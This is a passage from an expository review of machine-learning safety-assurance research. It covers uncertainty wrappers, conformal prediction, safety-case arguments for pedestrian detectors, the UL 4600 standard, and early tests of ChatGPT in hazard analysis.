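2. They run the model on labelled images and record these factors for each image, along with whether the model was right.
3. An algorithm turns the records into a decision tree, a series of simple questions that sorts images into groups with similar error rates.
4. They sort a fresh, representative set of images with the tree and count the errors in each group.
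5. For each group they calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level, so a group with few images gets a more cautious figure.
6. They add a separate check, for example of the car's GPS position, that estimates the chance that the car is outside the model's intended area.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model that reads traffic signs is wrong on 20 of 3,000 fresh images, or 0.7%. The tree splits the images only by whether it is raining. The model made no errors on the 2,000 dry images and 20 on the 1,000 rainy ones. At 99% confidence, the standard upper bounds on the error rate are about 0.23% for dry weather and 3.3% for rain. Now suppose it is raining and there is a 1% chance that the car has left the intended area, where the wrapper counts every answer as wrong. The combined figure is 1 − (1 − 0.033) × (1 − 0.01), or about 4.3%, which is six times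 the average error rate. With only 100 dry images and no errors, the bound for dry weather would rise to 4.5%.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give a similar example for a sign reader meant for Germany. Their bounds are 0.2% in dry weather, 1.7% in rain and 100% when the GPS position is in New York. The car can use such a figure to ignore a doubtful answer or take another precaution.

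The bound applies on average to a group of similar cases, and only if the fresh images resemble what the car will encounter. It also depends on engineers thinking of the right factors. If nobody measures fog, the tree groups foggy images with clear ones. The tree also splits cases at fixed thresholds, so the estimate may jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated pedestrian scenes. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but all five methods were slower and harder to interpret than a single tree, which a domain expert can read to check the reasoning.

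A car also sees the same sign in many successive images, and the model's errors on them are rarely independent, since a dirty sign may fool it every time. If the model has a 10% chance of error on each of three images, multiplying the chances to get 0.1% can therefore understate the risk that it is wrong on all three. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) gave the wrapper a memory of earlier images of the sign and added factors such as how often the model's answers had agreed. This improved the estimates on German traffic signs with artificially added rain, dirt and blur.

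*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the wrapper to models that identify types of blood cell. All earlier published uses had involved cars. Using the model's own answer as a factor improved the uncertainty estimates. Further factors did not help for the two cell types that the models already recognized very accurately. All 100 blood donors were healthy, and the team did not build the check that detects use outside the intended area, so the study does not show how the wrapper would perform on blood from sick patients.

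### What the wrapper and conformal prediction guarantee

At the 2023 edition the group compared its wrapper with conformal prediction, a better-known method that gives a set of possible answers. Engineers first measure how well the model's scores fit the correct answers on labelled examples not used to train it. They then choose a threshold that, say, 90% of the correct answers pass. For a new image, the method returns every answer that passes, perhaps "speed limit 50" and "speed limit 80". The set contains the correct answer with the chosen probability, whatever model is used, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains.

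That probability is an average over all cases, so the method can do worse on hard cases and better on easy ones. The method also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled examples, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that the guarantee may fail when conditions change. The wrapper has the same weakness. Small datasets cause another problem, because the usual guarantee also averages over the sets of examples that engineers might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the single predictor that a team has. The wrapper's confidence level already serves a similar purpose for its own estimates.

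Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, found that the uncertainty wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers. This is unsurprising, since conformal prediction was not designed for that task and the wrapper's inventors ran the comparison. More interestingly, a combination of the two methods adjusted sets of answers to the difficulty of each case better than the other approaches did, and came closer to the promised probability of including the correct answer for particular kinds of case.

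The wrapper has had some uptake outside research. In January 2024, DIN, the German standards body, published a specification on uncertainty in machine learning that uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*. Kläs was deputy chair of the group that wrote the specification. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes how the institute and IAV, an automotive engineering company, applied the wrapper to an existing AI component. Fraunhofer IESE is the inventors' own institute, and it took part in both cases and is the source of both accounts.

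### Arguing that a pedestrian detector is safe

An error estimate is only one piece of evidence in a safety case, which has to connect it to the claim that the car is safe. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) sets out such an argument for a pedestrian detector. The argument's top claim is that the detector meets its safety requirements often enough in a defined environment.

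The level below this is a kind of contract between the detector and the rest of the car. It lists assumptions, such as that street furniture or a pushchair may hide part of a pedestrian. If the assumptions hold, the detector must, with at least a set probability, meet guarantees such as finding pedestrians above a given size and placing them within a set number of pixels of their true position. The bottom level is the evidence, such as the share of test images on which the detector succeeded.

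The difficult step is from a good test score to good performance on the road. Burton's team identified four claims that engineers must support to justify it:

- The test images can reveal the faults that matter.
- They represent the conditions in which the car will drive.
- A better score really does go with safer performance.
- The result extends to situations that nobody tested, including causes of error that nobody has thought of.

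The argument also needs support for the assumptions about the environment, the choice of requirements, the training method and the training data.

To examine the first claim, the team trained a small network on street photographs and found ten internal signals that respond to the lower half of the body. On 383 photographs from Munich, each signal was active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians, but for at most 25% after the team masked the lower half. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed what the network was relying on. However, the team chose these signals because they respond to the lower body, so the experiment does not show how often the detector would miss someone standing behind a parked car. The requirements in the example also have letters in place of numbers, whereas SMIRK's requirements include the numbers.

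*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe et al., 2020) cited this work and organized its own template around four weaknesses of neural networks: poor performance, instability, faulty internal logic and internal workings that are hard to inspect. Engineers derive requirements from each weakness and collect varied evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. The template came out of KI Absicherung, a publicly funded German project on safe AI for automated driving.

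Engineers can check a network's internal logic even though it isn't readable. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, trained simple add-on models to recognize concepts such as "eye" from a network's intermediate results. An engineer can then test rules about these concepts. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) gives the example that where there is a head, there should also be a person. Such rules caught a substantial number of errors while the network was running. It is still hard to show that a template based on known weaknesses covers all of them.

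### Gaps in the logic

Even perfect evidence that a detector scores well may not be enough to show that it is safe. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021), presented at WAISE in 2022, showed this with a detector that draws a box around each pedestrian. Developers usually score a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A box that cuts off part of a pedestrian can score well, although the car may drive into the part left out. A box that is far too big can score badly, although a car that stays out of it will not hit the person inside.

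They therefore called a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the whole of the correct one, and added a step that enlarges every box. On the training images, they measured how much each box would have to grow and took the largest values. In their example, the step makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. Their first argument for this step relied on E1 and E2 below.

| Label | Claim |
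|---|---|
| Goal | On the road, the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian |
| E1 | The detector behaves on the road as it does on the training images |
| E2 | On the training images, the enlarged box always covers the labelled box |
| E3 | On the training images, the labelled box always covers the pedestrian |
| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C |

When the team translated this convincing-looking argument into formal logic, the goal did not follow from E1 and E2 alone. They had to add E3 and E4 to prove it, and they checked the proof with PVS, a program for mathematical proofs. E4 is obvious to a person, but E3 is a real safety requirement, because if someone labels the training images carelessly and leaves out an arm, the enlarged box may leave it out too.

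This also affects methods that combine the confidence in each piece of evidence into an overall figure for a safety case. With full confidence in E1 and E2, such a method could give 100% confidence in the goal, even though the goal does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the figure is at most an upper bound.

Their proof shows that the goal follows from the claims, but not that the claims are true. They chose an extremely strong version of E1 to keep the example simple, and it would be very hard to establish for a real road. The goal also covers only one of the two hazards in the SMIRK analysis. Bigger boxes make the car treat more free road as blocked, which could lead to ghost braking.

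*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise requires safety cases for the most capable general AI models to have logically valid steps and credible evidence, though there is no sign that the idea came from WAISE. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) adds that researchers who propose a safety method should show that it reduces safety-related failures. Neither Burton's team in 2019 nor Cheng's team measured this.

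### UL 4600, a standard for the safety argument

Philip Koopman, a member of WAISE's steering committee, was working on a standard that would require a safety case for fully autonomous vehicles. He and three co-authors described the approach at the 2019 workshop. The standard would set out what the safety case had to cover, and both would change as developers gained experience. Outside assessors would help preserve the lessons.

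Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organization, published the result as UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. It applies to vehicles that no human driver supervises and requires a safety argument that covers risk analysis, testing, data integrity and other topics, according to UL (2020). A car cannot pass or fail UL 4600 as it would a crash test. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Companies do not have to hire an outside assessor, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, although the 2019 proposal had treated external assessment as essential.

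UL published a second edition of UL 4600 in March 2022, which revised several requirements, including those for safety cases. The third edition added self-driving trucks a year later, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's online store still listed this edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

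UL 4600 is the most prominent standard connected to WAISE, but it did not originate there. The trade press had reported UL's plans in April 2019, five months before the meeting in Turku, and Koopman and his co-authors thanked the team already drafting the standard. At WAISE, they had an early chance to explain it to other safety engineers.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that experience with real autonomous vehicles calls for new definitions of safety. Industry standards emphasize reducing the risk from hazards that engineers have identified, and they assume that a person supervises the vehicle. Removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns, especially on open roads, where unexpected things happen.

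### Language models in hazard analysis

A safety case can only deal with hazards that someone has thought of, so a language model that could suggest more would be useful. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) tested this with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, using a common method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, engineers describe the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. For every command, the engineers ask whether it could cause harm if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too short or too long.

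The system was a water heater, and the main danger was water leaving the tank at more than 90°C. Diemert and Weber described three versions of it to ChatGPT and asked 78 questions, such as whether switching on the heater too early could make the water too hot. They marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Share of words that were incorrect |
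|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 36% |

In one answer, ChatGPT correctly said that opening the inlet valve too early would not overheat the water, but wrongly added that the inflow does not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank. Even the incorrect explanations sometimes helped, because checking them gave the two researchers new ideas.

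Even the most complex heater in the experiment was far simpler than a car, and there was no comparison with engineers working without ChatGPT. The questions also came from a fixed list of commands and timings, so the results do not show whether the model could find a hazard that people had overlooked.

GPT-3 is long out of date, so its error rates are only of historical interest. Later results in the related field of security risk analysis were more favourable. *Beyond Words* (2024) describes an earlier study in which a model with extra training for the task did better than six human experts and worked faster. In its own tests, models with extra training were more accurate, while models that looked up documents before answering gave fuller and more practical advice. It still recommends using the models to assist experts, who could then concentrate on the wider analysis.

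Research on hazard analysis has moved into safety journals. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), on the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, cites Diemert and Weber alongside several journal articles from 2025 and 2026. One of these articles is about whether a language model can do a HAZOP, a structured review of how a process might depart from its design, with no human involved. Diemert and Weber had proposed using a model only alongside a human analyst.
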